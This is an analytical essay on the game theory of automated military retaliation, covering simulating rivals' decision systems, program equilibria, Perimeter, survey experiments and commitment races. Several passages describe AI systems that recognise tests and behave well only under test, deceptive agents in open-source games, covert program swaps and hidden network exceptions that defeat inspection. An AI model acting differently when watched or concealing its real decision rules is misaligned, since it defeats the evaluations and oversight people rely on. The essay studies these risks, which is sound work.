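Some attackers sometimes strike without first simulating the defender. Retaliating against such an attack leaves the defender 2 points worse off than yielding, but a retaliation rule saves it 4 points whenever the attacker simulates first. The rule is therefore worth having if the attacker simulates first in more than a third of cases.

One equilibrium of the game lies exactly on that boundary. With *c* = 1, the attacker simulates the defender first one time in three and otherwise attacks without simulating, and the defender retaliates 10% of the time. The attacker gets 2.6 points on average, compared with 4 if simulation didn't exist, and the defender still loses 4. If simulation becomes easier and *c* falls, the attacker still simulates one time in three, but the threat weakens because the defender's retaliation rate is *c*/10. In another equilibrium,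 the attacker doesn't attack and the defender keeps *r* above the threshold for that value of *c*. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium two real rivals would reach.

The equilibrium in which the defender gains nothing reflects a known problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games a commitment loses its value if observing it has even a small cost for the other side. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* shows that in contests of effort the commitment loses all its value, whatever the size of the cost.

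Small errors in observation can do the same damage. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise removes the advantage of moving first. The reasoning applies to software too. If an attacker is convinced that the defender's system always retaliates, but its slightly unreliable copy of that system predicts yielding, it should conclude that the copy is wrong and hold back anyway. The defender could then drop the retaliation rule without being attacked, and an attacker that works this out stops believing in the rule. This argument assumes that the rule has some drawback even when nobody attacks, such as the risk of false alarms.

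Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens objected that Bagwell's noisy game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium close to the one he eliminated. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, ran the noisy game under many models of learning and found that the outcome without the advantage was possible under almost all of them. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that if the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy, an equilibrium exists that fully preserves the value of commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test of a game like Bagwell's, in which experienced players' choices didn't support his result.

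The experiment is the only one of these studies with real decisions, and its results favour commitment. Its players may have trusted a mostly reliable signal. Software that reasons further than people do might not trust it, so the experiment is weaker evidence about machines than about governments.

### When an attack might be a simulation

All of these results assume that the defender's system cannot tell a simulation from a real attack. That uncertainty gives it a reason to retaliate. Retaliating against a real attack leaves it 2 points worse off than yielding, but retaliating in a simulation saves it 4 points by preventing the real attack. A system that reasoned this way would retaliate whenever it put the chance of being in a simulation above one third, even if no officer had bound it to do so in advance.

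*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a similar effect in AI testing. A developer may test an agent several times and deploy it only if it behaves well each time, while the agent can't tell tests from real use. Repeated testing gives the agent an incentive to behave well most of the time, even if its goals conflict with the developer's.

The same uncertainty is dangerous in a real war. A system that is 90% sure it is in a simulation will retaliate freely, and if it is wrong, both sides suffer the worst outcome in the game. Engineers who wanted a credible threat might welcome this readiness to retaliate, but the system would also not hesitate when a false alarm looked like an attack.

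A system that can recognise a simulation can retaliate in every test and yield in reality. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how this undermines testing. Suppose there is an even chance that a coding assistant is malicious, and that a malicious one would write insecure code 1% of the time. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000. But if the assistant can tell when it is being tested, passing is almost no evidence that it is safe. Likewise, a planner who simulated 1,000 attacks and saw retaliation every time would learn very little about how a system that recognised the simulations would respond to a real attack.

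The ability to recognise tests can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to stop fast replication by checking for it in test episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly only during the tests. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests. Language models sometimes notice tests as well. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7 correctly concluded that it was being tested.

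A system is harder to fool with a simulation when it interacts with more of the world. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a program that takes a few numbers and returns a donation cannot tell that it is in a simulation. A program that logs in to its owner's bank account could check many details, and a convincing simulation would have to reproduce the bank's website. A strategic warning system that receives live satellite, radar and radio data is much closer to the bank example. A single missile battery that reacts to speed and distance is closer to the donation program, and most such systems don't reason about whether they are in a simulation.

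The same paper examines whether two agents could use this uncertainty to cooperate when each is tempted to exploit the other. Showing both agents one simulation of their encounter isn't enough, because once they have watched it they know that they are in reality, where they gain by exploiting each other. The paper therefore proposes a device that nests simulations inside each other, with a 1% chance at each step that it won't start another. An agent that has watched some simulations could still be inside a larger one, so it has to consider how its behaviour will look to any agents watching it.

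Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with the chance of a further simulation acting as the discount factor, *δ*. The two sellers in the earlier pricing example would need a chance of at least 50%, and the device provides 99%. The same threats can also enforce unfair deals, such as one that requires an agent to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Both sides would have to submit their programs to the device, and rivals are unlikely to do that unless they are already willing to let each other inspect their software.

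### The fear that a rival has a copy

A state seldom knows whether its rival has a working copy of its decision system. Suppose the system retaliates at random 30% of the time, and the state thinks there is an even chance that the rival has a perfect copy. A rival without a copy holds back. A rival with one attacks in the 70% of cases where the system will yield. If the state loses 4 points in each unanswered attack, its expected loss is 1.4 points. Using physical noise to make the random choices would cut this loss to zero, because the copy could not predict them.

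A worried state might instead plant false information. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the simulated party could supply fake code or change the real code afterwards. A state could let a rival steal a version that always retaliates while using one that doesn't. This would deter a rival that believed the copy was real. But once rivals suspect the trick, a state with a real retaliation rule can't prove it by showing them its software.

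In *Invisible Stop Signs*, LaMonica (2021) uses France's Maginot Line to argue that too little secrecy can weaken deterrence. The Germans knew where the fortifications were and sent their main attack around them in 1940. A state that opens its system to one rival may also reveal it to others. According to Jelnov and colleagues, Saddam Hussein didn't fully cooperate with weapons inspectors before the 2003 war partly because he thought proof of his weakness might encourage Iran and Israel to attack.

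Copies also go out of date. If the defender retaliates half the time and running the simulation takes 1 point off the attacker's payoff, simulating first turns an expected loss of 3 points into an expected gain of 1, but only while the copy still matches the fielded system. An attacker that finds a gap therefore has a reason to strike before the next update. If the defender announces the date of that update, the attacker knows how long it has.

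## What changes if both sides can inspect each other's decision rules?

A stolen copy of a rival's decision rule goes out of date, and the rival may not know the copy exists. Two rivals could instead show each other their current decision rules, and each could then make its own rule depend on the other's. The theory of such arrangements is exact, and some of it is two decades old. The experiments are recent and small, and no public source describes two states opening their military decision systems to each other.

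### Restraint in a single round

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a new missile or hold back, with these payoffs to the state choosing:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2 | −1 |
| Build | 3 | 0 |

Each state gets 1 point more by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and get 0, although each would get 2 if both held back. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

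In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose both states submit a program that holds back if the rival's code is identical to its own and builds otherwise. Both then hold back. If one state instead submits a program that builds, the code no longer matches, so its rival builds too and the state gets 0 instead of 2. Neither side gains by changing its program alone, so restraint is an equilibrium even if the states meet only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

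Readable programs can also support the threat in the basic deterrence game. Suppose the defender's program always retaliates, and the attacker's program attacks only if it reads that the defender's program would yield. Because the attacker can read the defender's commitment to retaliate, it doesn't attack, and both sides get 0. A defender that switched to yielding would lose 4 points, and an attacker that attacked anyway would lose 10.

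Mutual inspection adds equilibria without removing the old ones. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any pair of fixed moves that was an equilibrium in the original game remains one when the players submit programs. Two states that both build regardless of the other's program are therefore still in equilibrium, and so are an attacker that always attacks and a defender that always yields.

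### From identical code to proof

The identical-code program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change the program's behaviour. Rival states have different forces and engineers, but they would have to agree on every character of the program. If one state fixed a harmless bug before the other did, both would start building missiles.

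A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the rival's code will hold back against it. It holds back if it finds one and builds otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no rival can exploit this program, because it holds back only if its rival does too.

When the program meets its own copy, each seems to be waiting for the other, but both hold back if they search through long enough proofs. Let P be the statement "this program holds back against its copy". The code guarantees that if a short enough proof of P exists, the program will find it and hold back, which makes P true. The code is available to the proof system, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system which can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, the program finds it, and both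 copies hold back. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) reports that this also works between versions written in different programming languages.

The outcome depends heavily on the program's default action. Duclaux and colleagues also analysed the reverse program, which holds back unless it can prove that its rival will build. Two copies of it build despite that default, because Löb's theorem also applies to the statement "this program builds against its copy". When the reverse program meets the one that builds by default, it holds back while its rival builds, so it gets −1 and the rival gets 3.

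These proofs are possible because the programs are a few lines long. No general procedure can work out the behaviour of every possible program, and a rival could write its code to be hard to analyse. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to formally verify a general program written by an adversary.

### Simulating a program that simulates back

A program can avoid proofs by running the rival's code and copying what it does. If the rival's program works the same way, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in which the program has a small probability of holding back without simulating anything.

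Suppose that probability is 5%. Two such programs run a chain of about 19 nested simulations on average before one of them holds back outright. Each program above it copies that move until both real programs hold back. Against a rival that always builds, the program still holds back 5% of the time, so the rival averages 0.15 points instead of the 2 it would get from restraint. Restraint remains an equilibrium in this example as long as the probability is below two thirds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two sides don't have to choose the same probability.

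In recursive joint simulation, the device from the previous section, both sides watch the same nested simulations of their encounter. Kovarik and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a repeated game by comparing how much each round counts. In a game that continues with probability 99% after each round, every round's payoff counts, but a round that comes after *k* others happens with probability 0.99^*k*. In the device, the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last, and only the real encounter counts. If the chance of a further simulation at each level is also 99%, the real encounter comes after exactly *k* simulations with probability 0.99^*k* × 0.01. The weights are proportional, so any pair of strategies has the same average payoffs in both cases once the repeated game's total is multiplied by 0.01.

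In the missile example, an agent that has watched only restrained simulations has a 1% chance of being in the real encounter, where building gains it 1 point. In the other 99% of cases, the agents watching see it build and then build too, which reduces the real payoff from 2 to 0. Building therefore loses 1.97 points on average, and would be worthwhile only if the chance of a further simulation were below one third.

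Both sides must be unsure how many simulations there will be. If the device always ran exactly three, an agent that had seen all three would build, an agent that had seen only two would expect this and build too, and so on back to the first.

### Many stable outcomes, including bad ones

Because of this equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games also applies here. If the chance of a further simulation is high enough, any average outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each side gets more than a hostile rival could hold it to. In the missile game, a state can always secure at least 0 by building, so any outcome that gives both sides more than 0 can be stable.

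One stable outcome is very lopsided. The first state builds whenever the number of simulations is even, the second always holds back, and any departure from this leads both to build. The first state averages about 2.5 points and the second about 0.5. The second accepts this because it would get 0 if it departed. Both states building every time is also stable.

Kovarik and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about this because they expect both sides to submit their agents to such a device only if each expects to do better than without it, which would rule out the worst outcomes. This is less reassuring between states, since a strong state could make joining a condition for getting something else its rival needs, and a payoff of 0.5 is still better than 0. Mutual inspection makes restraint possible, but the two sides still have to agree on which arrangement they are enforcing.

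### Where a readable rule loses

Programs that can read each other's rules have reason to hold back only if both can gain from it. In the two-site game, one side's gain is the other's loss. If the defender's rule is to guard the north on odd dates, an attacker that has read the rule strikes the south on those dates. A more complicated rule doesn't help as long as the attacker can work out which site it will guard.

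Letting both programs react to each other also doesn't help, because no pair of fixed choices is stable. The defender can still protect itself by choosing at random, as long as the attacker cannot predict the choice, but disclosing the odds doesn't raise its average payoff above 0.

Real rivals face both kinds of contest at once. A state may want its rival to read its rule for when to retaliate, but not its rule for where to place interceptors. Kovarik and colleagues offer a similar analogy, in which a person can show that they have no plan to betray someone without sharing their bank password. Revealing only one rule is easier in a system made of short rules than in a single neural network that makes both choices. Opening the whole network would also let the rival search it for weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

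### Language models as readers

Programs that analyse each other's code used to work badly in practice. In a 2013 tournament, programmers submitted programs that received their opponents' source code. Glass reports that the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Language models can read code without proving anything about it, and researchers have begun to test how well they do this.

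In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave several models 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

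A rival state would need more than this test, which measures how a program treats a partner that never betrays it. The state would most want to know how the program responds to a provocation. An error rate of 12% is also high for a program that controls weapons.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the open-weight model Kimi K2 write the programs. Two agents played ten stages in each run, and before each new stage, each could read the program its opponent had used in the last one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents used feints but did not score much better than their opponents. Programs examined the opponent's code much more in the first stage than afterwards, as the agents came to rely on what they had already seen.

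The researchers then calculated which types would spread if successful types multiplied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the honest cooperators or the deceivers, depending on where it started. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over every time, so readable code did not guarantee an honest outcome. The experiment also does not separate the effect of reading code from the effect of repetition, because the programs played each other for ten rounds in each stage, which gave them the usual reasons to cooperate.

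Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes all of it, and can base the choice on the other player's written strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Glass ran nine strategies against each other and themselves, for a total of 81 decisions. "Share if the other would share with me" came first with 59.1 points, "always share" came eighth with 48.1, and "always take" came last with 40.4.

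Two newer models judged the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. This agreement matters because a rival that misreads a strategy may wrongly refuse it a share. In this game, such a refusal lowers the strategy's payoff about five times as much as sharing once when it could have taken everything.

When two players both follow "share if the other would share with me", the rule is satisfied whether both share or both take, and the texts don't determine which will happen. The model chose sharing. Two armed rivals with matching conditional promises would face the same ambiguity, and their restraint would depend on how each side's model happened to resolve it. Glass's tournament also had a neutral judge that faithfully carried out every strategy, whereas rival states would have to trust each other's software to carry out the strategies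 they had inspected.

### Is the disclosed rule the one in force?

These results all assume that each state uses the program it discloses. Duclaux and colleagues drop that assumption. Suppose both states hold back because each has read the other's program. If one can install a program that builds but looks the same to its rival, the rival still holds back and the cheater gets 3 instead of 2. Restraint is therefore not an equilibrium. Their general theorem is that if both sides can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes in fixed programs are those of the original game, which in the missile example means that both build.

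Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter a state from swapping its program. Suppose an inspection catches a swap with probability *d*, and a state that is caught gets 0 because its rival builds too. Cheating is then worth 3 × (1 − *d*) on average, which is no better than the 2 points from restraint if *d* is at least one third. But if the new weapon gives a decisive advantage worth 10 points instead of 3, inspections have to catch at least four swaps in five.

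Duclaux and colleagues also simulated partial openness, using eight short programs and the same payoffs as in the missile example. They varied how much each program learned about its opponent's identity, from nothing (0) to everything (1), and how sure it had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, every simulated population ended in mutual defection at an openness of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. When they required 50% confidence, the change came at an openness of 0.14. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under complete openness. Military planners tend to want near-certainty and are unlikely to disclose everything. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and would not apply to real systems.

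A state could try to prove that it uses the disclosed system by publishing a digital fingerprint of the software file, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. An inspector could compare this fingerprint with that of the software on the command computers. This would show whether those computers held the disclosed system at that moment, but not whether the state had a second system in another building or would install an update the next day. Even a small update can matter, as the single rule added to KataGo did. But frequent updates are normal and often make a system safer, so a ban on them would also block safety improvements.

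Even a genuine, unchanged file may reveal little if it holds a neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe such a network as millions of numbers that another agent cannot interpret. Different sets of numbers can also produce the same behaviour, so comparing two files would not show whether the networks act alike. They instead have language models write each side's rule as readable code. They tested this on coordination games and a cooperative foraging game, where neither side had much reason to hide anything.

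Inspectors could test the network instead of reading it, but a test covers only the situations they try. Suppose a network always holds back except when 20 yes-or-no inputs take one particular combination. There are just over a million combinations, so 1,000 random tests would have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding the exception. The network's owners would know about the exception if they had put it there deliberately, but they might not if it had emerged in training.

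Some parts of a decision system are easier to check than others. A rule such as "retaliate only if the warning system reports an attack with at least 90% confidence" is short enough for a rival to read and for an inspector to compare with the installed version. But whether the rule would trigger retaliation in a given crisis depends on the network that estimates the confidence, which is harder to check.

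## Why might both sides hurry to automate retaliation?

A state that can't inspect its rival's software can still install a system that retaliates automatically and tell the rival about it. The rival must then decide whether to provoke that system. Schelling argued that a side can win a confrontation by giving up a choice in this way. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the car, he can no longer swerve, and if the other driver sees this, he has to swerve or crash.

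In the basic deterrence game, the defender would rather yield than retaliate, and automatic retaliation removes the option to yield. It also removes leaders' hesitation. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when his turn came to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

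### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind, called Perimeter or, informally, Dead Hand. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to an opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked.

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
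| Switching the system on | People |
| Detecting a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory | Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors |
| Checking whether the leadership could still communicate | The system |
| Handing over launch authority if the link was dead | The system |
| Deciding to launch | A lower-level official in a protected bunker |

On this account, Perimeter automated the judgement that an attack had happened and that the leaders were dead, but an official still decided whether to fire. Blair (1993), an American expert on nuclear command, explains that communications rockets would then fly for about 30 minutes, transmitting launch signals directly to the intercontinental missiles below. In a 1984 exercise, a radio station near Moscow ordered one of these rockets to launch. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards a test area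 in Kamchatka.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a fully automatic version existed. In interviews conducted for a Pentagon contractor and published by Burr and Savranskaya, General Andrian Danilevich said the military had explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Several others said the automatic trigger was deployed but would be switched on only in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz add that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

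Perimeter did little to change what American leaders expected, because Moscow didn't announce it during the Cold War. Its main effect was probably on Soviet leaders. In the 1960s, according to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet commanders thought that retaliating after an American first strike would be nearly impossible, so they wanted to be able to strike before one arrived. Political leaders who saw the danger in this insisted on hardened silos and better command systems, including the command rockets, so that the country could still respond after an attack. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, just as survivable forces reduced the temptation to strike in the surprise-attack game.

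### Testing the threat on voters and MPs

An automated system could also support an aggressive threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that Perimeter was a defensive system, meant to guarantee retaliation. They worry that a state could seize territory and use automation to convince others that it would respond with nuclear weapons to any attempt to free it.

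To test the idea, the two researchers ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders.

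The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. They also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. They were more willing to back down, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Still, between 42% and 47% of participants in both groups supported crossing it.

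The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible. The difference in willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

The third, in October 2024, put both versions to 117 British MPs. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also includes the MPs' answers to a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons.

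| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The automated threat made MPs about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line than the threat that left the decision to Putin, a net change of about ten people in a sample of 117. The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, nor did they think an accident significantly more likely. Most of the small rise in credibility came from mentioning nuclear weapons at all.

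Oddly, MPs became more willing to back down even though they didn't think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system and preferred to avoid the worst case. They also suggest that MPs may have found backing down easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. The experiments don't test either explanation.

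The results are decent evidence that automation can make a threat somewhat more effective against people, but they don't cover the hardest part of the strategy, which is convincing a rival that the system is switched on. Participants learned this from their own intelligence agencies. The effect would presumably shrink if a real rival had doubts. A rival's software might also respond no differently to an automated threat than to one that people would carry out.

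### The race to lock in first

If automation makes threats more effective, each side has a reason to automate before the other does. Suppose two states claim the same strait. Each can install a system that fires on the other's ships if they enter and that nobody can call off. The payoffs are illustrative, with the row state's listed first.

| | Rival stays flexible | Rival locks in |
|---|---|---|
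| Stay flexible | 0, 0 | −4, +4 |
| Lock in | +4, −4 | −10, −10 |

If only one state locks in, the other keeps its ships away and loses the strait. If both lock in, their systems fight. A state that knows its rival has already locked in does better by staying flexible, because losing the strait is worth −4 points and fighting is worth −10. So there are two equilibria in which one state locks in and the other gives way. Each state prefers the one in which it goes first, because going first is worth 8 points more than going second.

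If neither can see what the other is doing, there is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each locks in with the same probability, *p*. Locking in is then worth

4 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 4 − 14*p*,

while staying flexible is worth −4*p*. The two are equal when 4 = 10*p*, so *p* is 0.4. Neither state locks in 36% of the time, exactly one does 48% of the time, and both do 16% of the time. Each state expects −1.6 on average, although both could have had 0 by staying flexible.

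The value of locking in has the same formula as the value of attacking in the basic deterrence game. In that game, a 29% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, because it loses nothing by holding back. A state deciding whether to lock in will accept up to a 40% chance of war, because it may lose the strait if it doesn't.

Timing also matters, because a lock-in is worth +4 if the rival learns of it before choosing and −1.6 if not. This gives each state a reason to lock in early and announce it immediately. If both do so in the same week, each will have acted without knowing about the other's lock-in.

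In this model, the race is less likely when war would be more destructive. If both states lose *L* when they fight, each locks in with probability 4/*L*. At a loss of 20, each locks in 20% of the time, and both do so, causing a war, 4% of the time. At a loss of 1,000, war happens about once in 60,000 cases. This is the best argument against worrying about nuclear commitment races, but it assumes that each state knows how likely the other is to lock in. Suppose the loss is 10 and each state wrongly believes the other has only a 10% chance of locking in. Locking in then looks worth 2.6 points and staying flexible −0.4, so both lock in and war is certain.

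### Bullies, cowards and fair shares

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. He is concerned with "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, however unfair, unless its reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

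In his argument, an agent commits "first" if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. This is because an agent can be bullied only by commitments it knows about. Taking time to think is therefore risky. Both agents would make better commitments if they learned more about the world and each other beforehand, but an agent that stops to learn may discover that the other has already committed.

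Two agents that are trying to be fair can still end up fighting. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each decide early on to resist and punish bullying, but have different ideas of a reasonable demand. When they meet years later, they are locked into war. Their ideas come from two standard rules for dividing a gain, which can produce quite different splits. Suppose, for example, that two states have to divide ten units of seabed, and state A could use all ten but state B could use only five.

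- The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Each state gets 5.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each state the same fraction of the most it could have used. A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33.

If A has locked in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule, together they demand 11.67 units, and each regards the other as a bully. They would go to war over 1.67 units of seabed, although either rule would have given both a reasonable share.

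Kokotajlo considers the objection that people rarely make such threats. He replies that an AI system, unlike a person, could bind itself completely by changing its own code, and that others would find such a commitment easier to believe. A powerful system might also have less to fear from retaliation and care less about its reputation. He considers a second objection, that sensible agents would see the danger coming, and answers that the pressure to commit early makes them commit before they are wise enough to see it.

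He described these as strong claims that he held weakly, and he wasn't certain the problem was big. His agents also modify themselves, whereas an automated retaliation system would come from a government, which has voters, allies and a reputation to protect. Governments ignore history less than his agents do, but the software they install may not take it into account at all. A government that can't call its system off can no longer consider its reputation when deciding whether to retaliate.

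### When the alarm is false

Two automatic systems can coexist if each fires only after a nuclear attack on its own territory and neither makes a mistake. Suppose that each side has a 1% chance per year of a false alarm and that its system always retaliates. Over 30 years there are 60 chances for an accident. The probability of avoiding all of them is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one automatic war is about 45%.

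These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate, but the result is very sensitive to it.

| Yearly chance of a false alarm on each side | Chance of at least one automatic war in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

Giving a person the final decision can move a system down this table. An official who catches nine in ten false alarms reduces a rate of 1% to 0.1%. But people who work with a usually reliable computer tend to stop questioning it, a tendency called automation bias. If the official catches only half of the false alarms, the rate is 0.5% and the chance of war over 30 years is 26%.

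Two Cold War false alarms show why human judgment mattered. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and didn't pass the warning up. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming Soviet missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains that duty officers at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska could compare the analysis from NORAD, the North American warning command, with data directly from some of the sensors, because each appeared on its own set of displays.

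Neither false alarm would have made Perimeter hand over launch authority, because its sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and none had occurred. The imaginary Russian system in the British survey is much more dangerous because it would launch when its sensors detected a missile or a strike aircraft, and they would detect many of both in a war over Estonia. Requiring several independent signs of an attack can make a system far less accident-prone, but it will then respond more slowly and to fewer provocations.

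Leaving the system off in peacetime also reduces the number of accidents. If a state switches it on for only one week a year, and false alarms are equally likely in every week, a yearly rate of 1% falls to about 0.02%. But states would switch it on during crises, when exercises, alerts and damaged communications make false alarms most likely. The owners' fears can also bias the software. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective data that fitted their view of an aggressive United States, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

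### Refusing to reward a lock-in

One reply to the commitment race is that a sensible agent should refuse to give in to bullying, so that nobody gains by trying it. In the lock-in game, a state could make it a rule to fight whenever its rival locks in. A rival that knows this expects −10 from locking in and 0 from staying flexible, so it stays flexible.

The rule is itself a commitment, and it backfires if the rival locked in before learning of it, because fighting then leaves the state with −10 instead of the −4 it would get by giving in. If a state that always gives in can expect every rival to lock in, always fighting is better only if more than 60% of rivals would learn of the rule before choosing.

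A gentler rule, under which the state fights with a probability of 30% and otherwise gives in, is safer. It is enough to deter a rival that knows the rule, as in the basic deterrence game. Against a rival that doesn't know the rule, the state loses 5.8 points on average instead of 10, so the rule is worthwhile if more than about 31% of rivals would learn of it in time. It also makes war less likely when states honestly disagree about what is fair, and the two states in the seabed example would usually avoid one.

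Refusal doesn't require readable code, because the rival only has to believe the rule, and a reputation for standing firm can be enough. Readable code would help with the gentler rule, because outsiders can't easily tell a 30% chance of fighting from a 10% chance by watching a few crises.

### Commitments that depend on the rival's

A state can also commit conditionally, staying flexible as long as the rival's system does and locking in otherwise. If both states adopt this rule, both stay flexible, because a state that locked in unconditionally would now get −10.

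This is a program equilibrium, and it needs readable code or another reliable way to check what the other system will do. Without that, a state can only base its commitment on visible acts, such as a test launch or an announcement. By the time a state sees such an act, its rival has already locked in, and locking in too brings the war that the condition was meant to prevent. The states also have to write compatible conditions, or they end up in the seabed dispute again.

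Kokotajlo's agents could avoid some of this trouble by committing to very little at first, for example only to a procedure for choosing a fair division after they meet. The procedure could then use what each side has learned. But an agent that leaves its options open is easier to bully, so it would also need some way of refusing to give in.

### Making the collision less harmful

Another proposal is meant to limit the harm if both sides lock in. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer defined safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the players' representatives, such as AI systems, would have played the original game. The players don't have to predict the outcome or agree on what is fair.

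Suppose the two states in the strait agree that if both systems lock in, each state will accept a penalty of 5 points instead of fighting, such as giving up the strait to a neutral administrator. Each owner instructs its system to treat the penalty exactly as it would have treated a war, so each system still locks in 40% of the time, and both still do so 16% of the time. But each state now loses 5 points in a collision instead of 10, so its expected payoff rises from −1.6 to −0.8. No outcome is worse for either state than before.

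Both states benefit only if the systems are instructed to treat the penalty like a war. If the systems instead recalculated for the less destructive collision, each would lock in with a probability of 4/5. Both would lock in 64% of the time, and each state's expected payoff would be −3.2, twice as bad as in the original game. Making war less destructive can therefore leave both sides worse off if the systems change their behavior in response.

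A safe Pareto improvement can work without fully readable code, because nobody has to predict what either system will do. But each side must see the other's new instructions and trust that the other's system follows them, which is hard to check in a neural network. Both states must also accept the penalty when it falls due, and a government that has just lost its strait might prefer to fight after all.

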